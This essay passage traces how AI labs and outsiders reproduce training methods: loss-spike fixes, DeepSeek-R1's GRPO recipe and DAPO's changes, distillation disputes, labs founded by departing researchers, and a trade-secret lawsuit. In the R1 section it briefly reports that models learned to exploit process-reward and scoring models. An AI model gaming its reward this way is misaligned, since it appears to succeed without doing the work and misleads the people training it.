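The success of z-loss was puzzling, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to rounding. Suppose two tokens have logits of 0.2 and 0.9. The second is about twice as likely, since e^0.7 ≈ 2. If both logits drift up by 300, the ratio should stay the same. But the 16-bit format that BLOOM's engineers chose for its wide range can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512, so 300.2 and 300.9 both round to 300 and the tokens get equal probabilities.

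Chen and colleagues trained small models, with between 28 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at high learning rates to make spikes more common. They focused on failures that appear only after long training and from which the model never recovers. Using even less precision in the output layer made the failure happen sooner, and using 32-bit numbers there prevented it for as long as they trained. AdamW caused the average logit to drift away from zero because it divides each parameter's update by a measure of its recent gradients. Using a simpler optimizer for the output layer stopped the drift.

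In a separate test on short spikes, skipping the batch that set off a spike only postponed the next one, which gives engineers a reason to prefer the newer remedies to PaLM's. Spikes probably have causes other than rounding in the output layer. A jump in batch size can also produce one, because the learning rate rises before the optimizer has adjusted to the new gradients. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the cause of spikes in large runs as an open question.

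### What the open records contain

The most detailed public accounts come from projects that also release their data and code. Hugging Face's playbook describes the seeding fault and the bad shuffling in SmolLM3. Marin kept a similar record of its mistakes after it stopped the spikes.

One problem in Marin's training run was in how the software shuffled the data. To avoid storing a huge list, it calculated the position of each training example from a formula, p(x) = (ax + b) mod N, where N is the number of examples. The formula uses every example exactly once. But if a is 3, the examples in a batch sit only three places apart in the original order, so they may all come from similar documents. The team noticed the problem when the training loss shifted late in the run while the loss on held-out text stayed the same, and switched to a method that mixes the order more thoroughly.

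The other mistake was that questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had got into the training data. Surprisingly, this lowered the model's score, because it had seen the questions in a different format and did badly when the standard test added its own markings. It scored 54.7%, about 22 points below the weakest of the models Marin compared it with. After the team replaced the mathematics data and the shuffling method, then repeated the last stage of training, it scored 69.1%.

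*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces sudden changes in the loss to the training data. Two spikes at the beginning of the run came from passages with very little variety, such as one token repeated thousands of times. Later, the loss dropped briefly 16 times in each phase because sorting had put duplicate texts at the same position in each of 16 files. A team that knew only the advice on attention scores would not have known to check the data for either problem.

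*K2-Horizon* (2026) covers six models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The institute released 380 checkpoints, logs from 58 training runs and 21.6 terabytes of data. It also published its reasons for many settings. For example, it found that the best learning rate falls with the square root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. Its 32-billion model is 8.5 times the size of its 3.7-billion one, so the rule gives the larger model a learning rate about a third as high (√8.5 ≈ 2.9). The institute used 0.00015 for the larger model and 0.0004 for the smaller one.

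The researchers started with a batch size for the largest model close to DeepSeek-V3's. When they tested it on three small models, halving the batch size lowered the training loss by 3–5%. On held-out text, two of the models improved by 1.1% and 0.4%, and the third got slightly worse. They halved the batch size despite this thin evidence, which most reports would have left out.

### What the engineers still decide

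Large runs can still be unstable even though remedies have been published. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* describes three models that Arcee (2026) trained with Muon without a loss spike, but the institute had to return its largest K2-Horizon model to an earlier checkpoint 40 times. It trained its 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models on the same batches in the same order, yet had to do this 43 times for the smaller model and 13 times for the larger one. As with PaLM, the training text alone therefore can't explain the spikes. The institute suspects the learning rate, which it kept at its peak throughout pretraining for every model but the smallest. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that most spikes in an earlier model, whose learning rate fell during training, came in the first 40% of the run.

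Software at the institute checked the loss every half hour. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and went over 1.2 at least once, the software restarted the run from a recent checkpoint. These limits suit that model and its mixture of training text, so another team would have to choose its own.

Near step 199,540, the restarts stopped helping. Of the six attempts that got that far from the same checkpoint, five spiked in nearly the same place. Going back another 3,500 steps stopped these spikes, but new ones appeared about a thousand steps later, and the run restarted more than 40 times from one checkpoint before engineers went further back. The institute had deliberately left the software without a rule for this, so an engineer has to infer from repeated failures that something is wrong with the checkpoint and decide how far to go back.

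Gradients were little help with such decisions, since they rose noticeably only in the last ten steps before a spike. OpenAI's engineers also had to judge the health of GPT-4.5 from noisy measurements, which they compared to "reading tea leaves". A newcomer can now study hundreds of these cases in public logs and see what happened next. This is much closer to an apprenticeship than reading a finished recipe is, although a log doesn't usually show what would have happened if the engineers had chosen differently.

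The public cases are also small by the standards of the largest companies. Marin's model took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model, which uses 24 billion of its parameters for each token, took about 2.1 × 10²⁴. Meta designed its system for 100,000 processors and for training models that use 70 billion to 900 billion parameters per token. A model at the top of that range would need about 38 times as much compute as K2-Horizon's largest if it were trained on the same amount of text. Salpekar and colleagues explain how to keep so many processors working, but they don't publish a log of the model's loss or of the decisions engineers made when the loss rose.

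## Reproducing reasoning models from papers and from model outputs

By 2024 the main methods of pretraining were public, though running them at full scale still took practice. OpenAI's next advance came in post-training, and the company described the results but not the method. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced the model o1. Before o1 answers, it writes a chain of thought, a long passage of working in which it can check its steps and start again. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, it solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

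OpenAI wrote that it had trained o1 to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model became more accurate with more of this training and with more time to reason. The company did not disclose the algorithm, data or settings. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users, partly for competitive advantage, and showed them a summary instead. Most of what outsiders lacked was therefore concealed knowledge.

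### Guesses about search

Outsiders considered four main explanations:

- OpenAI had the model write many solutions and trained it further on the correct ones.
- A second model scored every step of the working, which researchers call a process reward.
- The model explored a tree of partial solutions, much as AlphaGo Zero explores moves.
- OpenAI spliced wrong attempts, corrections and right answers into single texts and trained the model on those.

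Search was an attractive guess at how o1 worked because it had worked well in Go and would explain how o1 could drop a line of reasoning and go back. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), an early attempt to rebuild o1, did not aim to match its performance, which the team thought extremely hard with so little information. In its first method, the team used tree search to find different routes to a solution and picked out routes that went wrong before they went right. A language model then explained the mistakes, and the team fine-tuned its own model on the result. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) made search one of the four components of its roadmap for reproducing o1.

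*DeepSeek-R1*, first published in January 2025, describes a much simpler method. The model writes each solution from start to finish, and training rewards it mainly for getting the final answer right. DeepSeek had tried process rewards but gave up on them because individual reasoning steps were hard to define and check, and the model learned to exploit the scoring model. DeepSeek also had no success with tree search. A language model chooses among 100,000 or more tokens at a time, compared with at most 362 moves in Go, and a partial proof is harder to evaluate than a board position.

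R1 shows that a reasoning model can be built without tree search, but not that o1 was. There had been hints that it was. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had said that his team was planning how to give o1 abilities such as backtracking when the model worked them out by itself. But outsiders had no good way to tell which of OpenAI's remarks to take literally.

About four months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, compared with 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek had a head start because in early 2024 it had published the learning algorithm used to train R1.

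### How R1 learns from its own answers

DeepSeek began with an experimental model called R1-Zero. It took its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and repeated these steps:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to a question with a known answer.
2. A program scores each solution. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. The model also earns a reward for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format.
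3. The program compares each score r with the rest of its group: A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. An update makes the model more likely to write the solutions with a positive A and less likely to write the others.

Suppose four of the 16 solutions are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for a correct solution and −0.58 for a wrong one. If only one solution is correct, its A rises to 3.87, so rare successes have a larger effect. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every A is zero and the question contributes nothing to training.

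This algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It keeps PPO's clipping but uses the group average in place of a second network that predicts the reward. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, so GRPO saves a lot of memory and computation. DeepSeek also penalized the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, and replaced that copy every 400 steps.

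Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions and 512 solutions. Over 10,400 steps, the share of AIME problems it solved rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also became much longer, although no one had asked for this.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1 by fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning as it had for R1-Zero. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and fine-tuned on all of them. A final round of reinforcement learning also covered helpfulness and safety. Judging those qualities required scoring models, which DeepSeek used only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because R1 started to exploit them.

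A newcomer who tested the method cheaply could easily have rejected it. DeepSeek's own early trials on general models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the method started to work only when the company moved to models of 32 billion parameters and more. (A 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics did improve.)

### From 30 points to 50

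In March 2025, about eight weeks after R1 appeared, *DAPO* (2025) described an attempt by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong to follow the R1 paper. The team used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because DeepSeek had published a result for it. DeepSeek's version scored 47 on AIME 2024, and the team's first run with plain GRPO scored 30. The team then added five changes one after another.

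| Change | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores solutions that hit the length limit, which had counted as wrong | 36 |
| Clip-higher | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Applies a penalty that grows as a solution nears the limit | 41 |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token the same weight, so long solutions count for more | 42 |
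| Dynamic sampling | Replaces questions that the model always or never solves | 50 |

The largest gain came from the last change, dynamic sampling, which follows from the formula for A. As the model improved, it solved more questions 16 times out of 16, so a shrinking share of each batch contributed to its training. The team therefore kept generating solutions until the batch was full of questions with mixed results. Because each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it, the table doesn't show what dynamic sampling would have done alone.

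Clipping with the usual limit of 0.2 removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a fifth. This doesn't restrict a token with a probability of 0.9, but for one with a probability of 0.01, the incentive ends at 0.012. Unusual ideas therefore gained probability slowly, and the model's solutions soon became nearly identical, so *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 0.28.

The fuller version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the limit for R1's first round of reinforcement learning as 10, which is 50 times the usual value, and calls the setting crucial. The list of contributions credits Zhibin Gou with proposing a large limit. The January version printed the formula without a value, so a reader would naturally have used the default. The formula also treated each solution as a single unit and didn't specify how to average over its tokens, which another of the five changes addresses.

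The *DAPO* team suspected that DeepSeek had omitted critical details, and it pointed to several other groups with similar trouble. It reached a similar score by its own method, without recovering DeepSeek's settings, in half as many training steps. Its 3-point lead is less than one question, since the two AIME papers for 2024 contain 30 questions in total. The team also trained only on mathematics, using 17,000 questions rewritten to have whole-number answers like AIME's, while DeepSeek had included code and science. The missing details initially left a strong team 17 points behind, but only for about two months. ByteDance then published the code and data, so the next team could start from a score of 50.

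DeepSeek had released R1's weights but not its training code or full data, so Hugging Face had launched Open-R1 in January to rebuild the missing parts in public. The project planned to copy DeepSeek's smaller models first and the reinforcement learning second. It did the first part using solutions collected from R1, and by May it had a 7-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's.

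### What the Nature version added

Nature published a peer-reviewed account of R1 in September 2025. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* quotes the judgement that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review, which is rare for an AI company. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the supplement disclosed for the first time that R1 had cost $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the base model. The sum excludes failed trials. Even so, a company that already had a good base model could afford to repeat the training many times, and its main obstacle would be not knowing how.

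The fuller account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives the learning rate, the sampling settings and the number of questions in each subject. Its advice for reproducing the work is to use a large enough base model and a reliable way to check answers, and to alternate reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. The researchers also released the models and samples of the data, but this is still not enough to rerun the work.

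DeepSeek's comparison of GRPO with PPO on a set of mathematics problems also shows how much one default can matter. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when a setting called λ was 0.95, the default in most public code, but nearly matched it when λ was 1.0. A comparison at the default alone would have overstated GRPO's advantage.

Some of these details matter less with enough compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 processor-hours on such training for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that some choices, such as how to average the loss, mostly changed how fast a model improved and had little effect on its eventual performance, while other choices did affect it. A team without the right details can therefore make up for some of them by training longer, but it can't know which ones until it has run long experiments or read about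 someone else's.

### Noise and random rewards

A 30-question test is very noisy. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each question, its score on a single pass has a standard deviation of √(0.25/30) ≈ 9 points. *DAPO* reports scores averaged over 32 passes, which would reduce this to about 1.6 points. Luck could still explain the steps of one and two points in its table, particularly as a second training run might have come out differently, but it could not plausibly explain the overall rise from 30 to 50.

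Many groups took less care. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) retested published models under the same conditions and found that scores changed with the random seed, the wording of the prompt and even the hardware. Most gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller than reported, while gains from fine-tuning on worked solutions held up better. Lucky runs and weak baselines are an old problem, made worse here by a widely used test that is very small.

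Researchers can also report a real gain but misidentify its cause. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing. The Qwen model already tended to reason in computer code, which was useful, and the researchers think that clipping in the training algorithm strengthened the model's existing tendencies even when the rewards carried no information.

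Qwen models were a popular choice for this research, so the results of some published methods may be due to the base model. A laboratory that applied such a method to a different model might see no gain and wrongly conclude that the paper had left something out. *DAPO* also used a Qwen model, though a larger and more general one, as did the DeepSeek run that was its target.

The evidence for R1 itself is stronger. Its predecessor gained 62 points on AIME, far more than noise could produce. DeepSeek also tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which came out after the training. R1 solved 75% of the problems, compared with 80% for o1. But DeepSeek's researchers agree that much of the ability was already in the base model. Its pretraining text contained many worked solutions, and reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

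### Learning from another model's answers

A follower can skip most of this work through distillation, training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek tested both routes on Qwen2.5-32B. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, the figure that ByteDance's team had tried to match. The same base model scored 72.6% after fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples from R1's development.

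The second route also takes little compute. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, or 4.3 billion in all. One pass through them takes a 32-billion-parameter model about 6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than half a percent of what Hugging Face used to train SmolLM3, a much smaller model. Most of the compute went into creating the teacher.

A student model trained on a reasoning model's outputs learns to check its work and change course because those outputs contain examples of both. The team training the student doesn't learn which rewards produced that behaviour, where to set the clipping limit or which methods failed, much as a laboratory that bought a TEA laser didn't learn from the purchase how to build one.

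The *O1 Replication Journey* team found the same thing in November 2024, two months before R1. Its second report, whose title includes the question "Big Progress or Bitter Lesson?", described distillation as a shortcut that produced long reasoning more cheaply and reliably than the team's own tree search. Zeng and colleagues objected that the teacher's ability limits what a student can learn this way. DeepSeek also thinks that surpassing the best existing models will still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

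### The accusations against DeepSeek and others

Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. DeepSeek gives a partial reply in the fuller R1 paper, saying that it pretrained its base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly, but DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such answers in the last phase of pretraining.

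DeepSeek can't have copied o1's raw reasoning from the public service, because OpenAI hid it. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so the model's original training text could not have included o1's answers. After this training, it solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. The method therefore works without o1's answers, but the experiment doesn't establish how much DeepSeek's much stronger model benefited from OpenAI's earlier models.

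In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI renewed its complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee the same month. Both companies compete with the firms they accused, and the evidence is in their own account records, which outsiders can't inspect. If Anthropic's count is right, the three companies together collected about 20 exchanges for every example DeepSeek used for its small models, though an exchange may be much less useful than a full worked solution.

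A company that relies on distillation has to wait for each new teacher model, and copying is harder when the teacher's reasoning is hidden. But distilled examples can give the company's own reinforcement learning a better start. The student may then overtake the teacher if the company already has a strong base model, a good way to check answers and engineers who can keep the training stable, none of which come with the teacher's outputs.

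## New laboratories founded by researchers who left

A company without engineers who have trained a leading model can hire them from a rival. Sometimes such engineers leave to start their own company, and its results give some idea of how much know-how they took with them.

### A common yardstick

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

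The table shows how many months each company took to release a model within 5 points of the best score at that time. The last column compares each company's best model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had the highest score (162.5) in the data of 1 September 2026.

| Company | Start | First model within 5 points | Months | Points below the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | About 37 | 0 |
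| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 28 | 6.3 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 15 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 10 | 7.3 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | No score | | No score |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | None | | 12.3 |
| Meta, from its hiring drive | June 2025 | None | | 7.3 |

The 5-point limit is arbitrary, and the results depend on it. With a limit of 6, Anthropic would take about 31 months, xAI 21, and Mistral and Meta 10 each. With a limit of 3, DeepSeek would take 18 months, meeting the limit with its R1 model. The scores are also uncertain by several points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Mistral Large 2, for example, runs from 122.6 to 129.2.

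The best score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since September 2024, so a 5-point gap now represents about four months of progress, down from about ten. DeepSeek-V2 came within about 3 points of the leader in May 2024 but still scored below GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. Thinking Machines and Meta have had to catch up while the best score was rising at the faster rate.

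Some early models are missing from the data, which begin with Claude 2 for Anthropic and a December 2024 version of Grok-2 for xAI. xAI had first released Grok-2 that August, when the best score was 130. If the August version scored close to the December version's 130.8, xAI needed 17 months, not 28. Epoch AI requires at least four test results for a score. It also warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them to the tests more aggressively, which would inflate the scores of DeepSeek, Mistral and Thinking Machines.

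### Anthropic, Mistral and xAI

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic, which therefore began with part of a team that had already worked together. The group included Tom Brown and Ben Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had studied how models improve with scale.

Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022. In September 2023, Amazon promised it up to $4 billion. Five months later, Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5, narrowly beating the previous highest score, GPT-4's 126.2. The founders' experience may have been essential, but a shortage of compute would explain the timing just as well.

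OpenAI's results after the split suggest that no single person held knowledge the company could not do without. It released GPT-4 two years after Anthropic's founders left, and Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, longer than any later model. Two other senior figures, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, left in 2024, yet OpenAI made nine of the 12 models that set a new record between December 2024 and June 2026. When researchers leave, the company keeps its code and their colleagues, who can evidently carry on the work.

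Mistral's three founders had recently worked with the methods that outsiders used to overtake GPT-3. Arthur Mensch had worked on Chinchilla at DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix on LLaMA at Meta. They raised €105 million within about two months and roughly €1 billion by mid-2024. That July, Mistral Large 2 came within 2.5 points of the leader.

Mistral has since fallen behind. Its Medium 3.5 model scored 142.5 in April 2026, slightly less than OpenAI's o1 scored 16 months earlier. Epoch AI has no score for Mistral Large 3, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, what the founders knew in 2023 seems to have been enough to approach the frontier in 2024 but not to keep up as it advanced. Mistral has also had much less money than its American rivals and has put much of its effort into smaller, cheaper models.

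Elon Musk founded xAI with 11 researchers, most of them from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. The company raised about $12 billion in 2024 and built one of the world's largest AI clusters in Memphis. Its Grok 4 model came within 0.6 points of the leader in July 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, more than seven times as many as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored about 3 points higher. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative. If they are roughly right, xAI used a lot of compute to make up for a less efficient recipe, even though its founders came from leading laboratories.

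About half of xAI's founders had left by early 2026, and the company's best model was 6.3 points behind in August 2026. The departures could have caused the gap, but people also leave a company because it is already struggling.

### Two OpenAI veterans start again

Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They raised $1 billion within three months and more in 2025, the year Gross left for Meta. The company said from the start that it would not sell products before it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Its absence from Epoch AI's data therefore doesn't show that it has failed, and outsiders can't tell what Sutskever's knowledge has enabled it to do.

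Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines in February 2025. Her cofounders included John Schulman, the lead inventor of PPO. The company raised about $2 billion that year, before it had its own model. The Indian Express article *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'* reports that the company now has about 200 staff and that two cofounders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

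Its first model came out 17 months after the announcement. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion parameters that uses 41 billion of them for each token. It trained on 45 trillion tokens, so pretraining took roughly

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

Inkling's training compute is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out three months earlier. The two models have nearly the same score, 148.7 for Inkling and 149.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So a team that included senior people from OpenAI got about as much from its compute as a Chinese company without such founders.

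That comparison supports the view that the important methods are public, but it can also support the opposite view. Thinking Machines' first large model matched what DeepSeek had reached after several generations, so the company's staff may have brought a lot of unpublished knowledge with them. They also had help that DeepSeek lacked in 2023. According to The Indian Express, they used other companies' open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to produce some of the early post-training data. They designed Inkling for customers to adapt, not only to get the highest score, and acknowledged that it wasn't the strongest model available.

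### DeepSeek's home-grown staff

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, came from finance. His trading firm, High-Flyer, funded DeepSeek and had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors before the United States restricted their export. High-Flyer's engineers had been running large clusters for years, so they had longer to learn than the ten months shown in the table.

In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who co-wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. Nearly a quarter had spent time at an American institution, usually a university. Zegart and Johnston could not see what people had learned at each place, and someone who had trained large models at a Chinese competitor would count as home-grown. Even so, DeepSeek did not depend on a group of researchers who had left OpenAI,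 Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

DeepSeek came close to the frontier twice in its first 18 months, with V2 and R1. It also used little compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Grok 4, released five months earlier, used about 120 times as much compute and reached almost the same score. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of four each year, as Amodei estimates, five months of progress would explain only a factor of about 1.8 of that difference.

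The remaining gap is too large to take at face value. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and DeepSeek may have learned from other companies' models. DeepSeek's scores may also overstate its general ability. But these errors would all have to be large to reverse the comparison. At the least, DeepSeek does not seem to have wasted compute because its researchers lacked colleagues from an American laboratory.

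Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in Epoch AI's data, about 5 points below Claude Fable 5 and higher than any model from xAI, Meta or DeepSeek.

### Meta buys experience

Meta had plenty of compute before its hiring drive, but its Llama 4 Maverick scored only 133.0 in April 2025, 11.6 points below the leader. In June, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them packages worth more than $100 million.

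The new laboratory released Muse Spark in April 2026. It scored 152.6, which was 6.0 points below the leader and a level the frontier had passed less than five months earlier. Until then, Meta's best score had been one that the frontier had passed almost 19 months before. (An alternative set of scores published by Epoch AI puts Muse Spark only 3.3 points behind, which would place it inside the limit after ten months.)

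This is the closest thing to a test of what recruits add, because Meta already had plenty of processors. But Meta also reorganized its research and kept buying chips, and public methods improved in the meantime. DeepSeek's results roughly indicate how much those methods could have contributed. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1, nearly the same as Maverick, and R1, the reasoning model built on it, scored 139.7. If Meta could have gained as much from R1's published method, that would account for about a third of its 19.5-point improvement. The recruits may have supplied much of the rest, but nobody outside the company can separate their contribution from the effects of an extra year's compute and better data.

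Buying people from several rivals did not put Meta in front. Its August model, Muse Spark 1.2, was still 7.3 points behind.

### What a leaver may lawfully carry

Most of these companies compete for staff in California, where the law makes it unusually easy to change employer. The state voids agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains that California also rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets companies in many other places argue that a former employee will inevitably use their secrets in a similar new job. In California, the company must show that someone actually did improperly acquire, disclose or use a secret.

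xAI tested these rules when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. It alleged that eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI that summer, and that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it did not plausibly connect OpenAI itself to any theft, but she let xAI try again.

The amended complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted the techniques he had used on Grok 4. Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend. She wrote that asking candidates about earlier work is routine and doesn't imply that an employer is pressing them for secrets (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). OpenAI says Li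 never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, Lin also held that even if Li had revealed a secret, OpenAI would only have received it passively, and a company must do something active to acquire a secret unlawfully. The candidate could still be sued. The article contrasts this with Apple's July 2026 suit against OpenAI, in which Apple alleges that a former engineer downloaded its files after leaving and that an OpenAI executive told candidates to bring parts and prototypes to interviews. No court has yet decided whether those allegations are true.

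xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. OpenAI had asked for about $1 million in legal fees, but on 30 September a judge refused because xAI's claims had fallen short without being "objectively specious", as Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports.

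An engineer can therefore take general skill to a new job, such as the ability to recognize a loss curve that looks wrong, but not code or documents. The engineer also may not lawfully pass on a compact secret, such as an unpublished setting that took months to find, but could easily remember it and mention it in conversation. The former employer would then struggle to prove that the rival had used it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls how to prove such use one of the thorniest questions in these cases, and Lin never had to decide it. Her rulings therefore leave open whether Li disclosed any method or whether OpenAI benefited.

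### Money, better papers and forgotten ventures

Investors gave Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines at least a billion dollars each before either had released a model, so both labs had talent and compute from the start. DeepSeek and Meta are informative because Meta had processors before it hired famous researchers, and DeepSeek had them without ever hiring any. Almost no leading team has had little money. Mistral comes closest, and it caught up quickly but then fell furthest behind.

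The public literature also improved between these foundings. Anthropic started a year before the Chinchilla paper and two years before LLaMA. The companies founded in 2023 could read about both and examine good open models. This may explain why Mistral and DeepSeek needed less than half as long as Anthropic, so their speed doesn't show that their staff knew more.

The companies in the table are also the ones people remember. Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI in 2022 and raised $1.3 billion in one round in 2023. Microsoft hired him and most of his staff in March 2024. Two inventors of the transformer helped found Adept in 2022 and soon left, and Amazon hired several of the remaining founders in 2024. Noam Shazeer, another inventor of the transformer, left Google and cofounded Character.AI. Google hired him back in August 2024. None of these three companies appears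 in Epoch AI's data.

Researchers who left founded these three ventures and five of those in the table. Only three of the eight are known to have come within 5 points of the frontier, and only Anthropic was that close in September 2026. The eight were hand-picked, so three in eight is not a success rate. Including less famous founders who failed would probably lower the proportion.

### Individuals, teams or compute?

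These histories offer little evidence that one well-informed person can take a laboratory's advantage to a new company. OpenAI kept setting records after several of its best-known researchers left, and no company founded around a single star researcher has publicly matched it. Mistral is the strongest evidence that individual know-how matters, since its three founders reached the frontier in 15 months. But they had already published much of what they knew, so DeepSeek's researchers could learn some of the same lessons by reading.

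Anthropic fits the team account best. A group that had worked together on GPT-3 left together to found it, and it is the only new company here to have taken the lead. Meta and xAI gathered strong people from several places, gave them enormous compute, and came close to the leaders but did not keep up. That is what one would expect if colleagues need time to build shared skill. But the pattern depends heavily on Anthropic, which also raised more money than most of the others.

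Compute alone can't explain Llama 4 or the apparent inefficiency of Grok 4, but it does seem to limit what skill can achieve, as Mistral's later results suggest. DeepSeek's record is the strongest reason to doubt that rivals need a leading laboratory's former staff. It repeatedly got to within months of the frontier with published methods, able local engineers and enough processors. Recruits can shorten that process, as they may have done at Meta, but the evidence that people's know-how matters most covers only the last few months of a lead.

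## Whether the lead is a few secrets or many small skills

A lead of several months could come from two or three valuable methods or from dozens of small improvements.

### One leak from an eightfold lead

Suppose a laboratory needs an eighth as much compute as its rival for the same performance. That lead could come from three tricks that each double its efficiency (2³ = 8) or from forty refinements that each improve it by about 5.3% (1.053⁴⁰ ≈ 8).

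If one of the three tricks leaks, the lead falls from 8 to 8/2 = 4. If one of the forty refinements leaks, it falls only to 8/1.053 ≈ 7.6, and the rival would have to learn 14 of them to halve the lead.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, an eightfold lead amounts to two years of progress, one trick to eight months and one refinement to 18 days. These times are only illustrative, because *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such estimates of training efficiency are misleading.

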